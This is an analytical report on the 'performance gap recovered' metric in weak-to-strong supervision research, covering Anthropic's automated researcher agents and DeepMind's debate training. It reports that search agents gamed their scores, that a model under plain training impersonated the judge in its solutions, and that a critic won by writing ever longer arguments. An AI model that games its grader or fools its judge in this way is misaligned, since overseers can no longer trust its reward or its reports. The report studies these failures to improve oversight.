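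The second student is more accurate and improved more, but its PGR is lower because it had a larger gap to close. A researcher asking how much of a model's ability the labels brought out should prefer the first result, while a developer who needs a good image classifier should use the second model.

Researchers have since made PGR the target of an automated search and used it to score debate training, so it matters that a high value can be misleading.

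### A student can reach the ceiling and still be mostly wrong

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) tried to improve the labels by asking the weak model several versions of each question and keeping the half of the questions it answered most consistently. They reported both accuracy and PGR. In both rows below, Llama 2 7B supervised the larger Llama 2 13B with filtered labels.

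| Test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.1% | 82.7% | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.8% | 6.5% | 7.4% | 0.43 |

The two students look about equally successful by PGR alone, but the second gets more than nine answers in ten wrong. The GSM8K ceiling was 12.6% with Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B as the strong model, so a student with a perfect PGR of 1 would be wrong about seven times in eight.

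The original experiments have a milder version of this problem. When Burns and colleagues trained the strong model on correct answers, it averaged 82% on one subset of the language tasks. A model with a PGR of 1 there would still score eight points below a 90% bar.

### Small gaps make PGR unstable

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a two-stage filtering method. First, the weak model answers each question ten times, and the strong model trains on the questions where the answers mostly agree. The trained strong model then answers the discarded questions, and the final training set includes the answers that it gives consistently.

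One of their tests was MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. With models from the DeepSeek series, the supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6%, and a student with ordinary training scored 16.8%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is only 8.2 points, and the PGR is 0.66. The next table shows, by our own calculation, how a one-point error in any of the three accuracies would change the PGR.

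| Accuracy with the error | PGR if it were one point lower | PGR if it were one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Student (16.8%) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Supervisor (11.4%) | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Ceiling (19.6%) | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Errors of this size are expected because the test had 500 questions, which gives the student's accuracy a standard error of about 1.7 points by this report's calculation.

Shi and colleagues checked this by also testing the DeepSeek models on about 5,000 questions. One student exactly matched the ceiling on the small test, with a PGR of 1.00, but its PGR on the large test was 0.76. Another student's PGR fell from 1.20 to 0.99. The researchers attribute the lower values to the supervisor's weaker performance on the larger set and consider the small test reliable. But the supervisor's lower score cannot explain the first student's result, because a student level with the ceiling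 would have kept a PGR of 1 if only the supervisor's score had changed. That student's PGR fell because its own accuracy dropped by two points while the ceiling rose by half a point (own arithmetic).

A small gap also makes PGR more negative when a student scores below its supervisor. In Guo and Yang's experiments, one student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor on GSM8K and another scored 18.5 points below on a test of ethical judgments (own arithmetic). Their PGRs were almost identical, at −2.43 and −2.44, because the gap was about one point on GSM8K and 7.5 points on the ethics test.

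The best results of the two-stage method on the smaller MATH test and on GSM8K show how far the measures can diverge.

| Test and models | Supervisor | Ceiling | Best student | Uplift (own arithmetic) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | +6.7 points | 1.21 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 48.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% | +24.6 points | 0.90 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | +11.4 points | 1.21 |
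| MATH, DeepSeek | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | +10.4 points | 1.27 |

The least accurate student has the highest PGR, and the student that improved most has the lowest. No student reaches 90% accuracy. These results are also the best of many attempts. For DeepSeek on MATH, Shi and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings and got PGRs from 0.07 to 1.27. Picking the highest of 20 noisy values tends to overstate the PGR.

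### When the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling

If the supervisor and the ceiling have the same accuracy, the formula divides by zero. If the supervisor is more accurate than the ceiling, the formula gives a misleading number.

Guo and Yang ran into this problem when Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B. On HellaSwag, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%. They treated PGR as invalid in such cases and left the cells blank. Filling them in shows why they were right (own arithmetic):

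| Test and training | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, ordinary | 89.4% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 9.3 |
| HellaSwag, filtered labels | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.0% | −2.0 |
| Ethics, ordinary | 89.4% | 86.5% | 66.9% | 7.8 |

The student that beat both its supervisor and the ceiling gets a negative PGR, while the student that scored 22.5 points below its supervisor gets 7.8, which would look like a great success to anyone who saw only the PGR. An average over several tasks could easily hide a value like this, so researchers should exclude such cases and report how many there were.

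### A poorly trained ceiling raises PGR

Burns and colleagues intended the ceiling to represent the best the strong model can do on a task. In practice it is the score of one training run, so a bad run lowers the ceiling and the student appears to have recovered more of the gap.

With Shi's two-stage method, the best student passed the ceiling in three of the four cases, so training on correct answers did not bring out everything those models could do. One possible reason is that the students learned from a language model's step-by-step solutions, which may have suited them better than the reference solutions.

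The GSM8K ceiling in Guo and Yang's study, the 12.6% that Llama 3 8B scored after training on correct answers, looks much too low. Shi and colleagues measured 74.8% on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version that the developer trained to follow instructions. In Guo and Yang's study, the best Llama 3 student trained on Llama 2 7B's labels scored 7.4%, which is a PGR of 0.24. With 74.8% as the ceiling, its PGR would be 0.02 (own arithmetic). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the developer's extra training may have taught the Instruct version new mathematics as well as bringing out what it already knew. Even so, 12.6% is only about one sixth of the Instruct version's score, and seems too low to be the limit of what the original model knew.

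In their reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the strong model extra training on conversation text, which improved it wherever the labels came from. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training, and PGR still rose by 0.1 to 0.2. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the improvement. Any experimenter who improves the student's training should make the same change to the ceiling model's training.

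### What the strong model can do without the labels

PGR uses the supervisor's accuracy as its floor, so all of the student's improvement over the supervisor counts as an effect of the labels, even the part the strong model could have achieved through prompting alone.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 78%. The PGR is 0.6. If the strong model would have scored 80% from a plain written instruction, the weak labels made it two points worse. (The numbers are invented.)

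Burns and colleagues found signs of this in chess. The pretraining data included chess games, and the strong models could solve some puzzles with no further training. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without any supervision.

Burns and colleagues also tried prompting on seven of the language tasks. Given five examples with correct answers, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as models trained on thousands. When the five examples had the weak model's labels instead, the largest models matched or beat students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way. Training with the confidence loss generally worked better than either of these weak-label methods. They conclude that the knowledge needed for many of these tasks is fairly easy to draw out of the largest models.

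This makes a prompted strong model an important baseline, though it may do better on today's tasks than on future tasks that people can't judge. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting works especially well on questions like those in the pretraining data, and the future tasks may not resemble such questions.

The weak labels did help in other experiments. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the strong model's activations, using correct answers as labels, and it averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks. When they first trained the strong model on weak labels and then fitted the classifier in the same way, it averaged 78%. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to predict from the model's activations, even though some of those labels were wrong.

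### Where the improvement comes from

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues ask how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. They suggest that the two models have different knowledge. For 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, they measured how similar the student was to its teacher before training. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a strong negative correlation between the models' similarity and the student's improvement.

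Dong and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for cases where both models are good enough for the task and the weak model's errors come mainly from noise in its training labels. In their example, the task is to recognise the make of a car, and the weak model might rely on the overall design while the strong one relies on the logo. The weak model's mistakes about designs then act like random noise for a student that relies on logos, and they average out over many examples. Where the two models rely on the same features, the student inherits the mistakes, and adding more weak labels does not remove them.

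In their model, *d*ₛ and *d*w are the numbers of independent features that the strong and weak models use, and *d*ₒ is the overlap between them. The weak model trains on *n* examples with slightly noisy correct labels and then labels *N* more for the student. When both models can represent the task perfectly,

student's error / supervisor's error = [*d*ₒ + (*d*ₛ / *N*) × (*d*w − *d*ₒ)] / *d*w

As *N* grows, the second term vanishes, and the ratio approaches *d*ₒ / *d*w. The fewer features a student shares with its supervisor, the more of the supervisor's error it can remove, up to nearly all of it when they share few. On this account, a high PGR depends on how pretraining shaped the two models as well as on the method of supervision. The same method could do well with one pair of models and badly with another of the same sizes.

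EleutherAI, a group that studies open-source models, tested how widely the basic result holds. It used a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. On four of them, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21. EleutherAI scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so these PGRs are not directly comparable with PGRs calculated from accuracy.

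The improvements on the basic method were much harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. That alone would be unlikely by luck (p = 0.013 in a one-sided sign test, own calculation), but EleutherAI's two tests, which also account for the size of the differences, were not significant (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). The confidence loss must therefore have done worse by relatively large margins on the other datasets. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect with models of this size, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains with GPT-4.

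EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The researchers expect that after many rounds, a student might learn whatever pattern pretraining had made most prominent, whether or not that pattern matched the task.

### Comparing the student with a strong model trained directly

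The weak model in these experiments learned from a set of correct labels. Dong and colleagues ask whether the developer could have skipped the weak model and trained the strong one on that set. They call their measure the outperforming ratio, or OPR:

OPR = error of the strong model trained on the small labelled set / error of the student

An OPR above 1 means the weak model's labels were worth having. If the OPR is below 1, the developer would get a better model, and save computation, by training the strong model directly.

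Their formulas give both measures for the same student. The table assumes 1,000 correctly labelled examples with some noise, 10,000 examples labelled by the weak model, a weak model that uses 200 features, and a strong model that uses 100. PGR here uses errors in place of accuracies. All the results are this report's own calculations.

| Overlap in features | PGR | OPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 7.5 |
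| 90 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the strong model would have done slightly better without the supervisor, even though the student closes more than half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With a large overlap, the student beat its weak supervisor but not the strong model trained directly.

OPR has a practical advantage over PGR because it does not need a ceiling, so a poorly trained ceiling cannot distort it. A badly trained baseline can still make the student look better than it is. OPR is also a ratio, so it does not measure how reliable the student is. A value of 2 could mean errors fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

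Either ratio can also fall while the student becomes more accurate. Dong and colleagues trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs. As they gave the weak model more correctly labelled photographs, the student's error fell steadily, but its PGR and OPR fell too, because the strong models trained on correct labels improved faster. A developer who chose the amount of labelled data by maximising PGR would have got a less accurate student.

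A study can prevent most of these misunderstandings by reporting the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. It can also show whether the weak labels were needed by reporting the strong model's scores from prompting alone and after training on the small labelled set, but few studies report all five figures.

All five scores require correct answers. EleutherAI concludes that even if a student happens to generalise well from weak labels, developers will have to verify that it did, and that doing so requires a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

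## An automated search that recovered 97% of the gap

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents proposed and tested methods, received a PGR for each one, and tried to raise it. Two researchers had already spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

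*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account. They chose this problem partly because a computer can grade it, so the agents could test ideas around the clock without anyone judging each idea's merits.

### The task and the search

The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Its supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an older model one-eighth the size. The main task was reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer), on which Burns and colleagues had recovered little of the gap.

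The training examples came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of people's preferences between chatbot responses. One part of the test used unseen examples from the same collections. The other part used RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models, to check whether a method also worked on data from elsewhere.

The two researchers tuned four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels
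- training only on the labels that the weak model gave confidently
- drawing answers out of the strong model without labels
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge.

They also tried a carefully written prompt with no training at all. Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked separately but shared findings and code. None had the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' PGR.

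The comparison between people and agents is uneven because the researchers tuned known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods. The agents also worked for 800 hours, compared with 112 hours for two people working eight hours a day for seven days (own arithmetic). The result is better evidence of what a large, cheap search can find than of how an agent's hourly output compares with a researcher's.

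### A method that scored 0.93

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The highest-scoring of these has four steps:

1. Search the strong model's activations for a pattern that separates better responses from worse ones, without using labels. The pattern alone doesn't show which side is "better", so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.
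2. Give more weight to training examples where the pattern and the weak label agree, then train the student briefly on this selection.
3. Make small random changes to the student's parameters, and move towards changes that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places.
4. Repeat the process with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out extreme values.

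The third step uses no labels either. If the student gives a response a probability *p* of being better, and a probability *q* after the two responses swap places, its score is

score = (1 − |*p* − *q*|) × |2*p* − 1|

A student that gives the response 0.9 in both positions scores 0.8. A student that favours whichever response comes first might give the same response 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, and would score 0.16 (own arithmetic).

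The method therefore relies heavily on what the strong model already knows, and uses the weak labels to guide that knowledge and to select examples. Wen and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to draw out the strong model's abilities by any legitimate means. But a PGR of 0.93 does not mean that the student learned most of what it knows about good responses from the weak labels.

### How many percentage points the search gained

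The text of Wen and colleagues' post gives PGRs of 0.23 and 0.97 but not the three accuracies behind each one, so readers can't convert them into percentage points from the text alone. The table shows this report's calculations of the gains for three hypothetical gaps between the weak model and the ceiling.

| Gap | Researchers' gain over the weak model | Agents' gain over the weak model | Difference |
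|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.2 points | 4.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 points | 2.3 points | 9.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 20 points | 4.6 points | 19.4 points | 14.8 points |

Wen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, so the first row is less likely than the others. But without the accuracies, readers can't tell how much better the agents' student was, or whether it was accurate enough to use.

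A separate study, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what the ceiling might be. It trained two larger Qwen models on correct labels from HelpSteer3. The weak model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 75.7%, and the strong one, with 8 billion, scored 79.2%. If Anthropic's gap had been that narrow, raising the share recovered from 0.23 to 0.97 would have added 2.6 percentage points (own arithmetic). Anthropic's gap was probably wider, because its weak model was much smaller.

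The 79.2% matters more when the bar is a fixed accuracy, because it means the larger of these models disagreed with people's preferences on about one pair in five, even after training on correct labels. If Anthropic's ceiling was similar, a student that recovered 97% of the gap would still fall more than ten points short of a 90% bar. Some of those disagreements may reflect inconsistent human preferences, in which case no model could remove them. Anthropic has released the code and datasets, so other researchers can measure the accuracies.

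### Why repeated scoring inflates the ratio

The floor and ceiling on the chat task stayed the same during the search, so PGR ranked ideas in the same order as the student's accuracy on that test set would have. The problem was that the agents could score as many ideas as they wanted on the same examples.

A method's measured accuracy is partly luck, because the method may happen to suit the examples in the test, so a search that keeps the highest scores favors lucky methods. Suppose that 100 methods are equally good and that their scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of one point. The best score will then be about 2.5 points too high on average, which adds 0.25 to PGR when the gap is ten points and 0.06 when it is 40 (own arithmetic). Similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

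*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways that luck can look like progress in a search. The search can pick the best of several candidates in one round, run so many rounds that some useless change eventually passes, or design later candidates around earlier scores. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two but fail for the third, because feedback from earlier scores makes the later candidates depend on the test examples themselves.

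Sun and colleagues measured the effect in a 200-round search in which a language model adjusted a program for classifying land by forest cover. Under the other acceptance rules they tried, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were not real improvements. Their own rule required stronger evidence as the search went on, and the model received only the decision on each change, not a score. This rule adopted no false improvements in their experiments, and the final program was about as accurate as the best one produced under the other rules. The false improvements had therefore exaggerated the progress without making the final program much worse.

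There is also evidence that reusing a test often does little harm. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets while repeatedly seeing their scores on a validation set. They summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens of technical shorthand and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the scores. The new agents largely matched the original performance. A summary that short can't contain much information about individual test examples.

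The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had not used. This advantage disappeared when new agents worked from the short summaries.

Anthropic's agents were between these two conditions, because they couldn't see the labels but could get unlimited exact scores and had a single number to maximise. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. They also found that the agents' methods stopped getting more complex while PGR was still rising, which is mildly reassuring. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97 across a substantial gap, but it could easily explain the difference between methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97.

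The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

### Mathematics, code and a larger model

An inflated score is less of a worry if the method also works on data not used in the search. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on two new tasks, in which the model had to judge whether solutions to mathematics or programming problems were correct. They let themselves retune each method's settings but not add or remove parts.

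The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second idea relies heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse on code.

The 0.47 is about half of what the best idea achieved on the chat task, but Anthropic points out that it is still twice the researchers' baseline. The 0.94 is good evidence that this idea was not specific to one test set.

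Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a different set of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description. But the technical post identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at that scale.

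This method corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how often the weak model errs on examples of each kind and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule:

probability that A is better ∝ strong model's probability for A × chance of this weak label if A is better

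Suppose the weak model is wrong 30% of the time and labels B as better. If the strong model gives A a probability of 0.9, the combined probability for A is 0.79, and the method overrides the weak label. If the strong model gives A only 0.55, the combined probability is 0.34, and the weak label stands. The inputs in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they only had it choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they had not tried this. Their explanation is plausible and resembles their account of the failure on code, where a method also relied on poor answers the model gave without training.

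The 0.5 points can't be converted into a PGR and compared with the earlier 0.78, because Wen and colleagues don't give a floor and a ceiling for this trial.

### Testing ideas on wholly new datasets

Poor transfer is a serious problem for this kind of research because developers supervising a superhuman model would have no correct labels, so they could not calculate PGR to guide a search. They would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and rely on it for tasks whose answers nobody knows.

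Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, and they also suggest using several datasets during the search. A second test split from other sources is not enough, because on mathematics and code, some ideas that exploited quirks of a dataset also did well on the split designed to be different. They caution that a method that suits small models may not suit large ones, and vice versa.

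Le and colleagues found similar failures in methods that people had designed. One of their student models had a PGR of 15.4 on its own dataset, where the supervisor and ceiling had almost the same accuracy. But on another dataset about harmless responses, it was 0.39 points less accurate than its weak supervisor.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put some of this advice into practice. They had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Their measure has the same form as PGR, but its floor is the untrained model and its ceiling is a perfect score, so a badly trained ceiling model can't inflate it.

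The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve on even one benchmark. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0 (own arithmetic). The researchers also hid another benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, whereas methods from a search on a single benchmark did not generalise.

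Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score was still inflated, because it was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Their experiment supports searching with several benchmarks and a hidden test, but it had no weak supervisor, so it does not show whether such a search would produce weak-to-strong methods that transfer.

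## Debate training that recovered 45% of the gap

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to win debates before a weaker judge, and reported that this recovered 45% of a performance gap. The lower end of that gap was the accuracy of a rival training method. Burns and colleagues had used the weak supervisor's accuracy instead, as did Anthropic's automated search, so the 45% and the search's 97% measure different things.

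### Three ways to reward the model

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They used half of the problems for training and the other half, the validation set, for testing. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout.

They compared three kinds of reward:

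- In plain training, the judge reads the model's solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes in favour. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).
- In debate training, the same model also plays a critic, which attacks the solution before the judge votes. The critic's reward is the share of votes against the solution.
- In training on checked answers, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

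The gap is the difference in score between plain training, the floor, and training on checked answers, the ceiling. The scores are for the trained model working alone. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the experiment that when the model is in use, they would keep only its first answer and discard the critic, which serves to make the reward more accurate during training.

| Training | Peak validation accuracy | Lead over plain training (own arithmetic) |
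|---|---|---|
| Plain (AI judge alone) | 72.63% | |
| Debate | 74.74% | +2.1 points |
| Checked answers | 77.30% | +4.7 points |

The 45% follows directly:

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Debate training therefore led to about 21 more solved problems per thousand. Kenton and colleagues call the absolute effect small, and consider it more important that accuracy held steady with debate training but fell with plain training.

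The fraction is also imprecise because the gap is less than five points. The published lower bounds for the three accuracies imply a 95% confidence interval for PGR of roughly 0.17 to 0.79 (own arithmetic). That interval is probably too narrow, because the model answered some questions several times, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating those answers as independent makes their statistics overconfident. The ceiling comes from a single training run, compared with three for plain training and four for debate.

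### Measuring from a different floor

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge solve the validation problems itself, and it got 66.70% right. Using that score as the floor is closer to the original definition of PGR. The next table also includes a floor of zero, which is about what random guessing would score on problems without answer choices. All the fractions except the 0.45 were calculated for this report.

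| Floor | Accuracy | PGR, plain training | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.63% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Judge solving the problems | 66.70% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Random guessing | about 0% | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The trained models are the same in every row. Someone could make debate look impressive by reporting that it recovered 76% of the gap between the judge and the ceiling, or useless by adding that plain training had already recovered 56%.

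The plain-training floor suits a developer who will train against an AI judge anyway and wants to know whether to add a critic. But the floor depends on how well the experimenter runs plain training. Kenton and colleagues tried two other methods without a critic. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Both did worse than plain training, and the numbered steps had a lower peak. Using that peak as the floor would have raised debate's PGR without the model solving any more problems. These results are some evidence that plain training was a reasonable baseline, unlike the adviser whose poor instructions inflated debate's lead on programming problems.

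The judge's 66.70% is a better floor for measuring how far a model can surpass its supervisor. However, it measures how often the judge can solve a problem, while the judge's task in training was to check someone else's solution, and a judge may be much better at one than the other. Kenton and colleagues also had not trained the judge on correct answers to these problems, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained their weak supervisors that way. Doing so would probably have raised the floor and lowered both fractions.

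A third possible floor is the model's score before any of this training, which was slightly below the judge's. The fractions would then be slightly above 0.56 and 0.76, and would show how much of the benefit of training on checked answers each method delivered without using those answers. I think this is the most useful floor for deciding whether to train at all, but it is little help in judging whether the critic was worth adding.

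The ceiling can also change with the size of the training set. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, training on checked answers lost more validation accuracy than plain training did. A smaller dataset would therefore narrow the gap, and the same 2.1-point gain would be a larger share of it.

### Comparing at the peak or at the end

All the figures so far compare the methods at their peak accuracy. Under plain training, accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. Under debate training, accuracy rose more slowly and then levelled off. Comparing only the peaks leaves out this difference and can understate what debate contributed.

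Kenton and colleagues found the peaks in accuracy by checking the model's answers against known correct answers. A developer with an AI judge and no known answers would see only the rising reward, so they would have no reason to stop training when accuracy began to fall and would end up with a model past its peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues plot the later accuracies but don't give the numbers. In the next table, the values for plain training are therefore invented in every row but the first, and debate and checked answers are assumed to keep their peak accuracies.

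| Plain training at the end | Debate's lead | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 72.63% (no decline) | 2.1 points | 0.45 |
| 70% | 4.7 points | 0.65 |
| 65% | 9.7 points | 0.79 |
| 60% | 14.7 points | 0.85 |

Debate is 2.6 points short of the ceiling in every row, so its PGR rises only because the floor drops. The end of training is therefore also an awkward point of comparison, since an experimenter can raise debate's PGR by letting the plain run deteriorate for longer.

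Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Debate therefore needed more steps to reach its peak, so an early comparison might well have favoured plain training.

Using the correct answers to choose each peak also introduces a smaller bias, because it favours lucky readings, as in Anthropic's search. Debate and training on checked answers both stayed near their maximums for longer than plain training did, so they had more chances of a lucky reading. If luck added one point more to their peaks than to the plain one, the real PGR would be 0.30 (own arithmetic).

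Other experiments show the same rise and fall. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's verdicts became better at reasoning problems, then lost accuracy sharply while its reward continued to increase. Stopping training early avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop required validation accuracy. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts also prevented the collapse. A developer who can obtain even a few reliable answers may therefore be much better off than one who has none.

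Whether methods are compared by peak or final accuracy can also change which looks best. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic model's scores as the reward. One setting reached a higher accuracy than any run trained with labels, but accuracy later declined in every setting, and the setting that gained most also declined most. When the scores were converted into yes-or-no decisions, accuracy did not peak as high, but three runs continued for more than 300 steps without drifting. The raw scores look better in a comparison of peaks, but the yes-or-no version is safer when there are no labels for choosing a stopping point.

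It is probably fairest to choose in advance a stopping rule that needs no ground truth and apply it to every method. Burns and colleagues tried such a rule, stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels. On their language tasks, it captured only about a third of the improvement in PGR that they would have gained by using the correct answers to choose when to stop (own arithmetic). Like debate, the confidence loss made the choice of stopping point less important, reducing the advantage of using the correct answers from about 0.15 to 0.05 for the widest gaps between supervisor and student.

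A developer without ground truth would still have had some warning in the DeepMind experiment. Under plain training, the model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Anyone who read a few solutions would have noticed them. The comments wouldn't have shown exactly where accuracy peaked, though, and a model might learn to exploit its judge in less conspicuous ways.

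### How well the judge's verdicts matched the truth

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge as well as the model, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC combines four counts: right solutions accepted (*TP*), wrong solutions rejected (*TN*), wrong solutions accepted (*FP*) and right solutions rejected (*FN*).

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

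A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In an invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 82% and its MCC is 0.46. If the model then learns to fool the judge, and the judge accepts 74 right solutions and 23 wrong ones, accuracy drops only to 76% but MCC drops to 0.17. Like macro-F1, MCC is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything.

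Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC. MCC fell steadily under plain training but remained stable for much longer under debate, which supports their explanation that the critic kept the reward accurate. But MCC, like accuracy, requires ground truth, so neither can be used to decide when to stop training.

The level of the judge's MCC was also a poor guide to the trained model's accuracy. In a second experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. They also let the model answer the critic in a third turn. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's in ordinary debate but declined at a similar rate. The trained model was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the judge gets worse may matter more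 than how good it is, although a lower MCC did slow learning.

Plain training went wrong even sooner with this weakened judge. A weak judge can therefore make debate look more valuable relative to plain training, though a developer would still be better off with the standard judge. A model can still improve while its judge gets worse. In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the model's accuracy rose even while its critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

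### The limit on the critic's words

The 45% recovery came from debate with a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy collapsed in those runs. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit.

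The three word limits gave similar results, and Kenton and colleagues averaged them with a fourth run that used a different prompt, so the 45% does not come from the luckiest setting. The average excludes the runs without a word limit. That is reasonable when the question is how well a balanced debate can work, but a developer who trains with debate for the first time, without a limit, should expect a much worse result.

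If the task had no known answers, a developer would also find it harder to discover that the critic needs a word limit. The developer would see the critic win almost every time, but could not easily tell whether it was fooling the judge or the solutions were bad. The limit has a drawback too, since a critic with 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues want to extend the work to tasks with no clear right answer, such as open-ended research. They suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of ground truth, while training with a smaller model and a smaller judge. An experimenter could then measure a floor, a ceiling and a peak as before, but the powerful judge's mistakes would affect all three. There may also be no more powerful judge for a developer's most capable model.

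## Fixed accuracy bars and what they leave out

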